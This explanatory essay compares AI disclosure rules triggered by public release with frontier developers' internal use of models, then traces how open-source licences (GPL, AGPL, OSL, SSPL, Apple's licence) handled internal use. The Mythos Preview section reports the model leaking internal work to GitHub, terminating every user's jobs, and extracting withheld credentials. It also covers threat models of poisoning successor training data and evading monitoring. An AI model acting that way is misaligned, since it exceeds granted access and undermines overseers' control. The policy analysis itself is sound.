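# Disclosure rules triggered by release, and AI models used only inside their developers

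## What is internal deployment, and what is the trigger of a disclosure rule?

Internal deployment means making an AI model available for working use inside the organisation that developed it. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do this with their frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Staff write code, run experiments and prepare training data with a new model while customers still have its predecessor. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that this period lasts weeks or months and that some models may never reach the public.

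Legislators in the United States and the European Union have begun to require developers to disclose what their AI models can do and what dangers they carry. Many of these duties start only when a developer lets outsiders use the model, even if its own staff already rely on it heavily. Open-source software licences had a similar problem decades earlier. Their duty to share source code began when a company distributed copies of a program, so a company that only ran the program on its own servers did not have to share the code.

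### The parts of a disclosure rule

A disclosure rule has to specify who must report, what they must report, who receives the report and when the duty to report starts. The event or condition that starts the duty is the trigger. A release-based trigger applies when someone makes a model or program available outside the organisation that holds it. A use-based trigger applies when someone puts it to a specified kind of use, whether or not outsiders ever receive it. For example, a developer that uses a new model to work on its own codebase could set off a use-based trigger without setting off a release-based one.

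The trigger is separate from the test for which developers the rule covers. In statutes on frontier AI, that test is usually based on training compute, the amount of calculation that went into making the model, and sometimes also on the developer's revenue. A company can be far above the threshold and still owe no report because the triggering event has not yet happened.

Disclosure rules also differ in who receives the information. A developer may have to publish a document, send a regulator periodic confidential summaries, or notify a regulator after a dangerous incident. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier models, contain all three kinds of duty, each with its own trigger. Whether such a law covers internal use therefore depends on the duty in question.

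Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, shows how much the trigger alone can matter. The policy commits the company to regular public risk reports. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, reproduces the relevant passage of version 3.0, adopted in February 2026. Under that version, Anthropic had to publish a discussion of how a new model changed the analysis in either of two cases. The first was if it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last report. The second was if it determined that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models, in which case it had 30 days to publish.

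### Mythos Preview from training to release

The stages a model passes through are well documented for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with exceptional skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. In pretraining, it learned from a very large body of data that included public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Post-training then turned it into an assistant that follows Anthropic's written account of how its models should behave. Anthropic reports in the system card, the public document that describes the model's abilities and test results, that it took snapshots of the model at various points and also had a "helpful only" version without safeguards. Testers examined snapshots while training continued, so testing overlapped with the other stages.

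Anthropic had let staff use snapshots of earlier models as soon as evaluations during training suggested they were ready. Mythos Preview looked capable enough to damage the company's own systems, so Anthropic added a 24-hour check. During that time, it gave access only to a small group of testers and kept the model out of agentic tools, which let a model run commands and edit files by itself. The testers ran roughly a dozen quick assessments. In one, they replayed a week of real requests from internal coding agents. In another, security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights (its numerical parameters), and it refused. The testers found no evidence that the model had coherent goals at odds with the company's, and Anthropic put the first version into internal use on 24 February 2026.

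The check did not catch the model's worst later behavior. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one case, the model posted internal technical work on a public GitHub page against the user's intent. In another, a researcher asked it to end a single evaluation job, and it ended similar jobs belonging to every user. Several times it extracted credentials that staff had withheld from it. Anthropic concedes that it did not know the level of risk when it first deployed these versions internally.

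Outsiders had the model before Anthropic announced it. On 26 March, Fortune (2026) reported on draft material that Anthropic had left in an unsecured data store, and the company confirmed that "early access customers" were already trying the model. Purely internal use had so far lasted 30 days at most. Anthropic announced the model in *Project Glasswing* (2026) on 7 April, the same day as the system card. The announcement named eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and said that many partners had been using the model for several weeks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more, as described in *Expanding Project Glasswing*. The company did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available.

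Delaney and colleagues count at least six weeks between internal availability and the public announcement, though outside customers also had the model for part of that time. When a release-based duty would begin depends on what counts as release. If release means first use by any outsider, the duty would have begun by 26 March. If it means an announced offer to selected organisations, the duty would have begun on 7 April. If it means general sale, the April launch would not have triggered the duty.

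Anthropic's own policy ran into this uncertainty. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company probably broke its commitment by waiting until 7 April, since its launch partners had used the model for weeks and the policy did not define public deployment. It reaches no firm verdict on the internal-use duty, because the 30 days ran from Anthropic's own determination and the policy set no deadline for making one. This is one outsider's reading of a voluntary document, and Anthropic may draw the line elsewhere. Still, even a reader who knew every date could not tell from the policy's text when the duty began.

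Other models have been used internally for longer before release, and outsiders often cannot tell how long. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. For GPT-5, Delaney and colleagues could find evidence only of the three weeks of pre-release access that OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Internal use may have started well before that.

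### Which models count as internally deployed

Researchers disagree over whether a model still counts as internally deployed once customers have it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "internal deployment" for systems available "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same wording, and also distinguishes internal deployment from development, the stage at which a tool exists but is not yet operational.

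*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines an internally deployed model by the work it does rather than by who can use it. Such a model performs privileged tasks inside the company, meaning tasks that materially shape the company's AI research, development or operational infrastructure. These include machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models and maintaining core systems. The paper calls a model that only its developer can use an "unreleased model", and treats such models as a related but distinct problem.

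Mythos Preview falls on different sides of the line depending on the date and the task. The last row of the table is hypothetical.

| Model and use | Exclusive use | Privileged tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview with staff only, working on AI research | Counts | Counts |
| Mythos Preview after outside customers joined, still working on AI research | Does not count | Counts |
| Mythos Preview with staff only, had Anthropic used it solely to analyse customer data | Counts | Does not count |

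Charnock and colleagues argue that the controls on a model, and the share of research it has taken over, matter just as much when the public can buy the same model. They accept that keeping a model inside its developer adds a danger, because outsiders can hardly judge its abilities or what a thief could do with it. But they expect such models to do privileged work anyway, so their definition would cover them. That is likely for a company's best research model, but less certain for a model that analyses detailed behavioural data to tune what a platform's users see, a use that worries Kwon and Casper.

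Exclusive internal use is also an awkward trigger, because the duty to disclose would end as soon as the developer gave one customer access. Delaney and colleagues avoid this by counting both unreleased models and internal versions of released models that have greater capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. A helpful-only copy of a model on general sale would then count. All of these cases fit the plain meaning of internal deployment, which is any working use inside the developer.

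### How use inside a developer differs from use outside

A developer that sells a model to outside customers trains it to refuse harmful requests, filters its outputs and restricts how customers may use it. These safeguards are weaker inside the company. Kwon and Casper expect developers to accept more risk there because the users are employees, the company controls the environment, and safeguards can reduce performance. Some research depends on having no safeguards. For example, in a trial on virology protocols, Anthropic gave participants a helpful-only snapshot of Mythos Preview to measure how much the model could help without them.

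Access differs more sharply. A customer's chatbot cannot execute code on the developer's servers, whereas an internal research agent may read proprietary code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion to the system card, describes Mythos Preview working on research, model training, security and the safeguards for deployed models, often as an autonomous agent. Although the model had no permission to manage access controls, Anthropic judged that it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions under study, and that limited permissions could not rule out any of the routes to harm.

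One of those routes is through successor models. Mythos Preview generated data inside Anthropic, and a model that writes or edits training data could in theory plant material that gives a later model bad goals. Anthropic saw essentially no sign that the model had a motive to do this. However, its automatic filters covered much but not all of the training data, and it rated its data review and monitoring as only a weak protection. Such a flaw would reach customers in a different product, so a disclosure duty triggered by that product's release would begin only after the internal model had planted the material.

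When a model is used outside the company, its problems can also come to light through customer complaints, independent research, journalism and comparisons by competitors. Kwon and Casper observe that internal use produces no such signals, and that outsiders learn only what the company decides to tell them. The company itself may watch internal use closely, as Anthropic did with automated monitoring of its agents. Some developers have also given outside evaluators access to their internal systems. Charnock and colleagues mention a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities. They also mention a 2026 METR assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their most capable internal models. Such access can replace some of the missing scrutiny for as long as the companies keep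 granting it.

### Why release became the usual trigger

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, before Mythos Preview, argues against waiting for release. Regulators require crash tests for cars, choking tests for toys and clinical trials for medical devices before sale, which makes sense because the main danger is to the consumer. A powerful AI model can endanger people who never use it, even while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal the weights, employees may secretly misuse the model, or an agent may pursue unintended goals, sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere. Testing before release does little to prevent theft, and it comes too late to prevent harm that internal use has already caused.

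METR reasoned from what could happen. The Mythos Preview incidents have since supported its argument about when the risk arises, because the model took unauthorised actions inside Anthropic weeks before the public announcement. They provide little evidence about how large the risk could be. The damage Anthropic describes was modest, and the company attributes the behaviour to reckless attempts to complete tasks rather than to a hidden goal.

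Theft fits less well with either kind of trigger. Delaney and colleagues think that stealing an internally deployed model is probably no easier than stealing one sold to the public, and METR points out that the danger persists for as long as the weights exist, even if all use stops. A duty aimed at theft would have to begin with training. METR also grants that secrecy provides some protection, and it does not ask developers to announce everything at once. It compares disclosing a model's dangerous abilities to disclosing software flaws, which finders often keep quiet until a fix exists.

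Lawmakers nonetheless had practical reasons to begin with release. A regulator can see a product on the market without the developer's help. A release also has a date and usually a fixed version that a report can describe. Inside a company, a model may change continuously through further training and new connections to other systems. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves no natural moment for a report. Anthropic adjusted the training of Mythos Preview several times after internal use began, so a report on the February version would soon have described a model that staff no longer used.

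Inherited assumptions also played a part, according to Kwon and Casper, who trace the gaps in current AI rules to three ideas from product regulation: that development ends before deployment begins, that risk comes from outside use, and that duties attach when a product enters the market. Not all safety regulation works this way. US nuclear inspectors work on site, and drug companies must submit trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before they test. Those regulators know what to inspect because the law requires companies to come to them first. Internal use of Mythos Preview began on a date as exact as that of its announcement, but outsiders learned the date only six weeks later, when Anthropic published it in the system card.

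## Why did open-source licences attach their duties to distribution?

The programmer Richard Stallman wrote the GNU General Public License, or GPL, to let anyone use, change and share a program without being able to turn it into a closed product. The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which he started in 1985, publishes the licence. Version 1 appeared in 1989, version 2 (GPLv2) in 1991 and version 3 (GPLv3) in 2007. *FSF Releases the GNU General Public License, Version 3* (2007) reported that almost three quarters of all free software packages used the GPL by then.

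The main duty under the GPL is to share source code, the form of a program that programmers write and edit. Companies often sell only the executable form, which a computer can run but people can hardly read. The GPL's drafters tied the duty to release because of copyright law and their view of what users should be free to do in private.

### How copyleft works

Under copyright law, anyone other than the owner of a program needs the owner's permission to copy it, modify it or distribute copies. The GPL gives everyone that permission, on conditions. The most important condition, called copyleft, is that anyone who distributes the program must offer the recipients its source code under the same terms.

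Under section 5 of the Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License v2.0 only* (1991), users do not sign the licence and do not have to accept it. But nothing else gives them permission to modify or distribute the program, so anyone who does either indicates acceptance. If a company distributes the program and withholds the source code, section 4 ends its rights, and any further distribution infringes copyright. Customers who already have copies keep their rights as long as they follow the terms.

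Under Section 6, each recipient automatically gets a licence from the original author, and the seller may not add restrictions. A customer can therefore change the program and resell it, and then has the same duties towards the next customer.

An open-source licence can require someone to provide source code only as a condition of permission to do something that copyright law reserves to the owner. This makes it weaker than a statute, because a legislature can order a company to report on something the company was always free to do.

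### The trigger in GPLv2

Section 0 of GPLv2 limits the licence to copying, distribution and modification, and adds that "the act of running the Program is not restricted". The licence also does not cover a program's output unless that output contains part of the program. The Free Software Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions about version 2 of the GNU GPL* confirms that a company may therefore write closed software in a GPL-licensed editor and build it with a GPL-licensed compiler, the tool that turns source code into an executable.

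The copyleft condition, in section 2(b), applies to "any work that you distribute or publish" that contains the program or derives from it. The distributor must license that work as a whole, at no charge, to all third parties. The Foundation explains that this requirement only gives everyone legal permission to use the work. The distributor does not have to send anyone a copy, and may charge any price for the copies it does supply.

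Section 3 also requires anyone who distributes an executable to provide its source code. A commercial distributor can supply the source with the program, or include a written offer, valid for at least three years, to supply it to any third party at cost. If customers download the program, the distributor can offer the source for download from the same place.

Two smaller conditions in section 2 do not mention distribution. Anyone who modifies the program must mark the changed files with a notice and a date, and must keep certain copyright notices on screen if the program is interactive. Read literally, these conditions apply even to a company that changes the program only for its own use. The drafters therefore knew how to attach a condition to modification alone, but did not do so for source code. GPLv3 later moved both conditions into its rules for passing on copies.

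### "Propagate" and "convey" in GPLv3

Several national copyright statutes use the word "distribute", but its scope differs between them. In some countries, for example, it was unclear whether a company distributes a program when it gives a copy to a related company. The Free Software Foundation's *Rationale for 1st discussion draft* (2006) explains that the drafters did not want to adopt any one country's meaning, so they defined their own terms.

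The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (2007) uses two such terms. To "propagate" a program is to do anything with it that would infringe copyright without permission, except running it or modifying a private copy. "Conveying" is narrower and covers "any kind of propagation that enables other parties to make or receive copies". A company that copies the program onto a second office computer propagates it. Sending that copy to a customer also conveys the program.

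Under GPLv3, only conveying a program triggers the duty to offer source code. Section 2 lets licensees make, run and propagate "without conditions" any program they do not convey, as long as their licence remains in force. For online services, the definition of conveying excludes "mere interaction with a user through a computer network" when no copy is transferred.

Contractors made it harder to distinguish internal use from distribution. Large companies often hire outside programmers to modify software for internal use, and pay other firms to run their data centres. The Free Software Foundation's FAQ on GPLv2 treats giving contractors copies for use off-site as distribution. But the Foundation's *GPLv3 Final Discussion Draft Rationale* (2007) concedes that GPLv2 was unclear on these arrangements and that the answer might depend on national law. The drafters thought the practices "basically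 harmless" and decided to allow them explicitly.

Under GPLv3, a company may convey a program to contractors solely to have them modify it exclusively for the company or provide facilities for running it. The contractors must work on the company's behalf and under its direction and control. They must also agree not to copy the company's own material outside that relationship. The company can keep only its own changes confidential, and the contractor receives everyone else's code with the usual GPL freedoms. The Foundation kept the allowance narrow so that nobody could use it to supply a program to customers. A company's modified program can therefore run on another firm's machines and still count as private, provided that firm runs it only for the company.

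The drafters also had to consider copies that leave a company in unusual ways. The Foundation reasons that a company does not violate the GPL if a thief takes a disc with an unreleased version, because the company did not intentionally distribute anything. When a company is sold or split up, section 10 of GPLv3 entitles a successor that receives a copy to the source code as well, if the predecessor has it or can reasonably get it.

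### Why the drafters chose distribution

Copyright law explains part of the choice. Owners clearly have power over changes to their work and over its publication, but their power over someone who merely runs a program is less certain. *Reading AGPL*, a guide to a later licence from the same family, suggests that the Free Software Foundation also disliked the idea of owners controlling how software is run, since sellers of closed software could use that power too. The Foundation counts running a program for any purpose among users' basic freedoms, and it insisted that its licences rested on copyright alone, without a contract.

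A contract could have gone further, since the parties can agree to almost any condition. According to *Reading AGPL*, US courts have since enforced the GPL as a contract in some cases, and US law has moved towards letting owners set conditions on use. The Foundation had therefore partly imposed the legal limit on itself.

Copyright law normally reserves modification to the copyright holder, so it does not explain why private modification was free of the source duty. In *Affero Licence/AGPL*, a post to a licensing mailing list, Terekhov (2008) relays an argument that copyright holders have less control over modification in the US than the Foundation assumed. US law allows the owner of a copy of a program to adapt it when this is an essential step in using it with a machine. According to the post, the court in *Krause v. Titleserv* applied this rule to new features that a business needed, including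 modem access for its customers. If that reading is right, a US company may need no permission to modify its copy internally, and a licence would have nothing to attach a condition to. However, the argument depends on the company owning that copy, and it would not apply in countries without a similar rule.

The main reason for leaving private changes alone was principle. Stallman had once shared an early version of the text editor Emacs on the understanding that users would send back all their improvements. *Free as in Freedom* (Williams, 2002) recounts how he grew uncomfortable with this "Big Brother" aspect and stopped demanding changes that people kept to themselves. "It was wrong to require people to publish all changes," Stallman told Williams, and wrong to make them send everything to one privileged developer.

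The Foundation extends the same freedom to companies. According to its FAQ, an organisation can modify a program and use it internally without releasing it. A programmer can also develop changes for a client under a contract that forbids release until the client agrees. The Foundation calls it "essential" that people can modify programs and use them privately without publishing the changes.

Distribution also creates a recipient to whom the duty is owed. The preamble to GPLv2 frames this as equal treatment, in that those who pass on a program must give recipients all the rights they have themselves and show them the terms "so they know their rights". Recipients can also help with enforcement, because a customer who receives an executable with no source code and no offer to supply it has evidence of a violation. The Foundation advises people in that position to check the facts and tell the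 copyright holder, who can then act. If the duty began with private modification, no outsider would have a copy to examine, and the copyright holder might never learn that a modified version existed.

### One company, three uses

Suppose a courier company adds a much better algorithm to a GPL-licensed program for planning delivery routes. Its duties under the licence depend on whether it distributes the modified program.

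**(a) It uses the program in its own offices.** The company doesn't have to give anyone the source code, even if the original author or a rival asks for the improvements. It can install the program on every computer it has, because the Foundation regards the company as making copies for itself. Its staff do not gain a right to take the program home or publish it. Under GPLv2, the company would at most have to mark the files it changed.

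**(b) It sells copies to other couriers.** The company must license the whole modified program under the GPL, including the new algorithm, and provide the source code in one of the permitted ways. If it does this through a written offer, GPLv2 lets anyone request the source, while GPLv3 limits this to anyone who has the executable. Under GPLv3, an offer made with a physical product must also last as long as the company provides spare parts or customer support. The company does not have to post anything publicly or send its changes to the original author. But it cannot use a confidentiality agreement to stop customers from sharing the program, so any buyer could publish the algorithm online.

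**(c) It lets other couriers use the program on its servers.** Customers enter their addresses through a website and get back a route. The program stays with the company, which can charge for the service and keep the algorithm secret. The Foundation says that under GPLv2, a company running a modified version on a website does not have to release the source. GPLv3's definition of conveying leads to the same result. But customers receive a copy of any code that runs in their browser, so *Reading AGPL* groups such scripts with distributed software.

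The couriers in (b) and (c) may pay similar prices for the same routes, and they depend on the program equally. But only the couriers in (b) can study the algorithm, correct it and hire someone else to maintain it.

### How the "ASP loophole" got its name

This difference mattered little while most people ran software on their own machines. Webster (2002), in *The Affero GPL*, observed that the GPL's rule worked well under those conditions and asked what would happen once software was hosted elsewhere on the network. The article's subtitle refers to a "distribution loophole". Companies that offered software over a network were then called application service providers (ASPs), so critics came to call it the "ASP loophole". *Reading AGPL* records another name from the same debates, the "Google Problem".

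The practice grew with cloud computing, where customers rent software and computing power on remote servers. Macdonald writes in *Open Source Licensing in the Networked Era* that cloud servers often ran open-source programs, such as the Linux operating system and the Apache web server. A provider could modify GPL-licensed software, charge for access to it and keep its changes private as an advantage over competitors. Macdonald considers this only an "arguable" reading of GPLv2, which does not address people who use a program on someone else's machine, but GPLv3 made the permission explicit.

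On another view, there was no loophole, because the licence deliberately left people free to use modified programs without publishing them. In its answer on websites, the Foundation partly supports this view by calling the practice a "special case" of that freedom. But it also concedes that a server open to the public is "hardly 'private' use" and that a licence could legitimately require source code there. The Foundation was considering such a rule for GPLv3 at the time, and meanwhile pointed developers to the Affero GPL, a variant with a network-use clause.

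GPLv3 did not include the rule. In its 2006 rationale, the Foundation said that developers held strong and conflicting views on public servers, and that it had "chosen not to add requirements" for them to the GPL. Individual developers could choose such requirements for their own code. The freedom in case (a) was thus a principle from early on, while the freedom in case (c) began as a consequence of wording about distribution. The Foundation knowingly kept the latter in 2007 because the licence's users could not agree on a replacement.

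## What happened when licences attached duties to use?

The Free Software Foundation left network services out of GPLv3 but published a separate licence for them later in 2007. Others had already written licences under which using a program could trigger a duty to share its source code. Under most of these, the duty applies when people outside a company use the program over a network. Apple and the software company Technical Pursuit extended the duty to a company's use of a program within its own business.

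### The first Affero licence

In March 2002 the software company Affero (2002) took the text of GPLv2, with the Foundation's permission, and added paragraph 2(d). Under this paragraph, if a web program comes with a button that lets visitors request its source code, anyone who modifies the program must keep that feature and use it to supply the modified version's source.

Later modifiers therefore owed network users nothing if the original author had never built such a button. The paragraph also covered only programs already intended for use over a network, so a company could turn a desktop program into a web service without triggering the duty. Affero kept GPLv2's statement that running the program "is not restricted".

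Section 2(d) also required immediate transmission by HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. This is hard to reconcile with the last of the ten criteria in the Open Source Definition, which the Open Source Initiative (OSI) uses to approve licences. That criterion requires a licence to be neutral between technologies. Mitchell (2018), in *OSD Copyleft Regulation*, takes this to mean that a copyleft licence cannot require people to distribute code using a specific technology.

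### The optional clause in the GPLv3 drafts

The Foundation tried a similar clause in its second draft of GPLv3. Section 7(b)(4) would have let authors require that source code remain available when their program ran as a network service. Brett Smith (2007) supported the clause's aim but explained in *GPLv3 and Software as a Service*, on the Foundation's website, why the Foundation had dropped it.

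The clause required people to keep certain source-delivery mechanisms already in the code. Smith asked what would happen if someone adapted the program to a different protocol, such as DNS, which computers use to look up internet addresses and which doesn't really support sending files. He also feared that the clause would make GPLv3 compatible with licences with "onerous" terms, such as an old requirement to credit a program's authors in advertisements.

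A separate Affero licence avoided both problems, and the Foundation let developers combine code under it with GPLv3 code. Smith also saw an advantage for people who disliked the requirement, since they could "just blacklist the AGPL". Under the optional clause, they would have had to check each GPLv3 program for the extra term. A separate licence made the duty easy to adopt, but it also let a company easily refuse all such software at once.

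### Section 13 of AGPLv3

The Free Software Foundation's *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (2007), or AGPLv3, is GPLv3 with a new paragraph in section 13. The OSI approved it in March 2008. The duty in section 13 has two conditions:

- The licensee has modified the program.
- The modified version supports remote interaction through a computer network.

If both hold, the modified version must "prominently offer all users interacting with it remotely" a chance to get its complete source code free of charge from a network server, by any customary means of copying software. As *Reading AGPL* explains, the terms on which users receive the code come from section 5, not section 13. Section 5 puts the whole modified work under AGPLv3.

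The courier company in the earlier example sells routes through a website and keeps its improved algorithm secret. Under AGPLv3, it would have to show its customers a link to the modified source code. It would not have to notify the original author, but any customer could send the author a copy.

If the company had never changed the program, section 13 would not require it to offer anything, however many customers it served. Kaufman, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, says in *Do I need to provide access to source code under the AGPLv3* that people often misunderstand this, and recommends offering the source anyway.

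The preamble to AGPLv3 describes a duty on "the operator of a network server", but section 13 attaches the duty to modifying the software. *Reading AGPL* suggests that the drafters chose this wording because the Free Software Foundation opposed conditions on running software.

This leaves a gap when one party modifies the program and another runs it. If a developer adds a feature and privately gives the result to a company, the company can argue that it modified nothing. According to *Reading AGPL*, this argument could well succeed, since a court would turn to the preamble only if it found section 13 unclear. A commenter on Kaufman's article considered that result absurd, because any company could then use a middleman to make its changes. A program's original author can narrow the gap by building in a link to the source. Operators then offer the source unless they remove the link, which is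 itself a modification.

AGPLv3 nonetheless defines modification broadly. The term covers copying from or adapting any part of the program in a way that needs copyright permission, except making an exact copy. Another commenter on Kaufman's article argues that a company modifies an AGPLv3 library when it builds its own product around it, even if it doesn't change the library's code.

Such duties are also weak because they depend on the user needing permission. The argument Terekhov relays, about an owner's right under US law to adapt a copy, was aimed at AGPLv3 in particular. If it is right, section 13 would not bind a US service provider that owns its copy, even if the provider adds features for its customers.

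### Employees and contractors under AGPLv3

The Foundation wrote section 13 for public servers, and the section's stated purpose is to give the public access to the source of any modified version the public uses. A program that only a company's own staff use falls outside that purpose. On any reading, section 13 gives outsiders no right to that program's source code, because it requires an offer of source only to people who interact with the program.

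Some internal uses also clearly fall outside the wording of section 13. If a modified program runs as a scheduled job overnight, or each employee runs a copy on their own computer, nobody is interacting with it remotely. Lawyers disagree about whether the section covers a modified program that staff use over the company's network, because it refers to "all users" and makes no exception for employees.

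In *Trigger for licensee obigations*, a discussion on an OSI mailing list, Lindberg (2019) argues that employees count as users, so a company must offer them the source code and cannot stop them from publishing it, because AGPLv3 forbids further restrictions on recipients. In a later message, he says he expects a court would read "all users" literally and that he has given clients the same advice. At the time, he was defending a new licence, the Cryptographic Autonomy License, which expressly imposes no duties on purely private use.

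McCoy Smith (2019), writing from the chipmaker Intel, replied in the same discussion that a licensee can be an organisation, in which case employees acting for their employer are part of the licensee. He also doubted that using a company's internal network counts as "remote interaction", but wondered whether working from home might change that. His point about organisations is stronger because it does not depend on where people work. It also matches the Foundation's view that a company copying a GPL-licensed program for its staff is making copies for itself.

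The question predates AGPLv3. Mitchell (2018), in *Private Changes in Free Software Copyleft Licenses*, notes that people naturally speak of distributing a program within an organisation. If a court read "distribute" that way in GPLv2, staff who received a modified version could claim its source code.

The table applies the two readings to a modified AGPLv3 program.

| Who uses the program | If employees count as users | If employees count as part of the company |
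|---|---|---|
| Nobody directly, because it runs a scheduled job | No offer required | No offer required |
| Employees on the internal network | Offer to employees | No offer required |
| Employees working from home | Offer to employees | Probably no offer required |
| Contractors working for the company | Offer to contractors | Uncertain |
| A supplier's representatives | Offer to the representatives | Offer to the representatives |
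| Customers | Offer to customers | Offer to customers |

It is unclear whether a company that modifies an AGPLv3 program must offer the source code to contractors who use it over a network. Like GPLv3, AGPLv3 lets a company give copies to people who modify or run the program solely for that company, and McCoy Smith thought this allowance might affect the answer. But section 13, which requires the company to offer source code to network users, applies "notwithstanding any other provision", so an allowance for handing over copies may not help when contractors only use the program over a network.

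Bloomberg, the financial data company, assumed that anyone with access to an internal program could claim the source code, so it changed AGPLv3 software only in ways it would be willing to publish. Kevin Fleming explained in the same discussion that the company could not guarantee that only employees would have access, since contractors, interns and suppliers' representatives might use the program too.

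Some later drafters stated the limit explicitly. A draft of another licence, copyleft-next, defined a network service as one that delivers software functionality to "third-party users", according to *Distribute, make available, publicly perform*, a message to the project's mailing list. That wording would exclude employees, though a contractor might still count as a third party.

AGPLv3's duties can also cover software that a company runs for its own purposes, if that software is combined with a program its customers use online. *Avoiding AGPL Abuse*, by the Latin American free-software group FSFLA, gives the example of a shipping company that combines such a program with an AGPLv3 component that manages the company's finances. The company must then make the whole combination available to those customers, even though the finance component does no work for them. FSFLA considers this an unintended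 use of the licence that is open to abuse.

### "External deployment" in the Open Software License

Lawrence Rosen, once the OSI's lawyer, took a more direct approach in the Open Software License (OSL). Section 5 defines "External Deployment" as any use or distribution that lets the program "be used by anyone other than You", including as an application over a network. The licence treats external deployment as distribution. Unlike section 13 of AGPLv3, this rule also covers unmodified programs.

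"You" can mean a company together with any entity that controls it, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, so a subsidiary can use the program without triggering the clause. The definition does not mention employees. Mitchell asked how the licence treats private changes and answered, "Frankly, I don't know."

Rosen's own examples show how hard it is to say when an outsider is using a program. In *License question* (Rosen, 2004), he imagined that Google had modified an OSL-licensed version of Linux in three situations:

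1. Google runs its public search engine on the modified system. Rosen thought that Google would owe nothing, because it delivers information and not software.
2. Google gives the system to other companies, which install it on their own servers to search private websites. This is ordinary distribution, so Google would owe the source code.
3. Google runs the system on its own servers, and other companies upload their internal information for their employees to search. Rosen intended this to count as external deployment, because it differs from the second case only in who runs the servers.

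In both the first and third cases, people type queries into a browser and receive results from Google's computers, so it is not obvious why only one counts as use of the software. Rosen conceded in the same message that the licence had not been entirely clear.

A year later, in *External deployment / Otherwise Make Available* (Rosen, 2005), Rosen reasoned that a Yahoo webmail customer uses the software on Yahoo's servers, because the customer directs it to fetch and display messages. Yahoo would therefore have to publish its changes if the software were under the OSL. Rosen had exempted web search, even though someone who searches the web also directs software on a distant server.

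*OVPL & "Otherwise Make Available"* (Rosen, 2005) states the general rule that making a program available for remote execution is external deployment, but publishing its output is not. An AI developer could avoid the duties under such a rule by keeping a model in-house and selling only what it produced, such as finished code or research results.

An earlier version of the clause had closed that route by also covering use of the program to "provide services or otherwise deliver content" to others. In *Open Software License*, a message to a Debian project mailing list, Rafn objected that delivering content is not the same as distributing software, and called the clause a "non-free use restriction". The version printed in *Open Source Licensing* (Rosen, 2004) refers only to distributing the program or making it available as a network application.

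### MongoDB's licence and the code around a program

Even where the OSL applied, companies had to disclose little code. In the webmail discussion, Rosen assured them that they would at most have to disclose their changes to the OSL-licensed program, never the other systems connected to it. A cloud provider could easily accept this if most of its investment was in those other systems.

In *A plea for an open source cloud copyleft license*, Riehle distinguishes the code a licence covers from the event that triggers its duties. He considers the AGPL's trigger clear, but concludes that the licence is "probably not" effective at keeping cloud competitors away from companies that build a business on their own open-source software. He worries that investors will stop funding such companies.

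MongoDB responded in October 2018 by moving its widely used database from AGPLv3 to its own licence, the Server Side Public License (SSPL), which requires much more code to be published. Its rewritten section 13 applies when someone offers the program's functionality to third parties as a service, whether or not they have modified the program. They must then publish, under the SSPL, the source code of the program and of everything else they use to provide the service, including management software, user interfaces, and monitoring, backup, storage and hosting software. The published code must be enough for a user to run the same service.

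Suppose the courier company keeps its addresses in an SSPL-licensed database. It doesn't have to publish any software when its own staff use the database to plan deliveries. The same is probably true when customers buy routes from its website, because the company is then selling route planning, not a database. If it began renting out the database itself, it would have to publish the software it uses to create accounts, make backups and bill customers.

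MongoDB submitted the SSPL to the OSI for approval, and reviewers objected on two main grounds. The Open Source Definition forbids discrimination against a field of endeavour, and they saw the licence as aimed at companies that sell cloud services. The definition also limits what a licence can demand of other software. Critics added that a provider often cannot put its surrounding software under the SSPL, because someone else owns it or it already carries an incompatible licence, so the condition amounts to a ban for that provider.

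MongoDB maintained that anyone could offer its database as a service if they shared the code, and that the SSPL extended the idea behind AGPLv3. The company withdrew its application in March 2019, acknowledging that the licence lacked enough support. In January 2021 the OSI said the SSPL was not an open-source licence, because it takes away the right to use a program for any field of endeavour.

The trigger alone does not explain the OSI's rejection of the SSPL, since the OSI had already accepted AGPLv3 and the OSL, which are also triggered by network use. The SSPL differs mainly in how much it requires once triggered, and that burden falls almost entirely on companies that sell the program as a service.

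### Licences that covered purely internal use

Apple (1999) wrote the Apple Public Source License for parts of its operating system. Version 1.0 imposed duties on anyone who deployed the code, and defined "Deploy" as using, sublicensing or distributing it "other than for Your internal research and development". The definition expressly included "any and all internal use" within a business, apart from that research and development.

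If the courier company had modified Apple's code and put it into daily use in its own offices, it would have had to publish its changes online and fill in a form on Apple's website explaining how to obtain them. The code would have had to stay available for as long as the company used it, and for at least twelve months. While the company was still experimenting, it would only have had to keep a complete, dated record of its changes.

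The licence did not bind Apple, which reserved the right to use and develop its own code without following these terms. A company that owns all the copyright in a program needs no licence to use it. So even the strictest licence of this kind applied only to people who built on someone else's work, but an AI developer that deploys a model internally has usually made the model itself.

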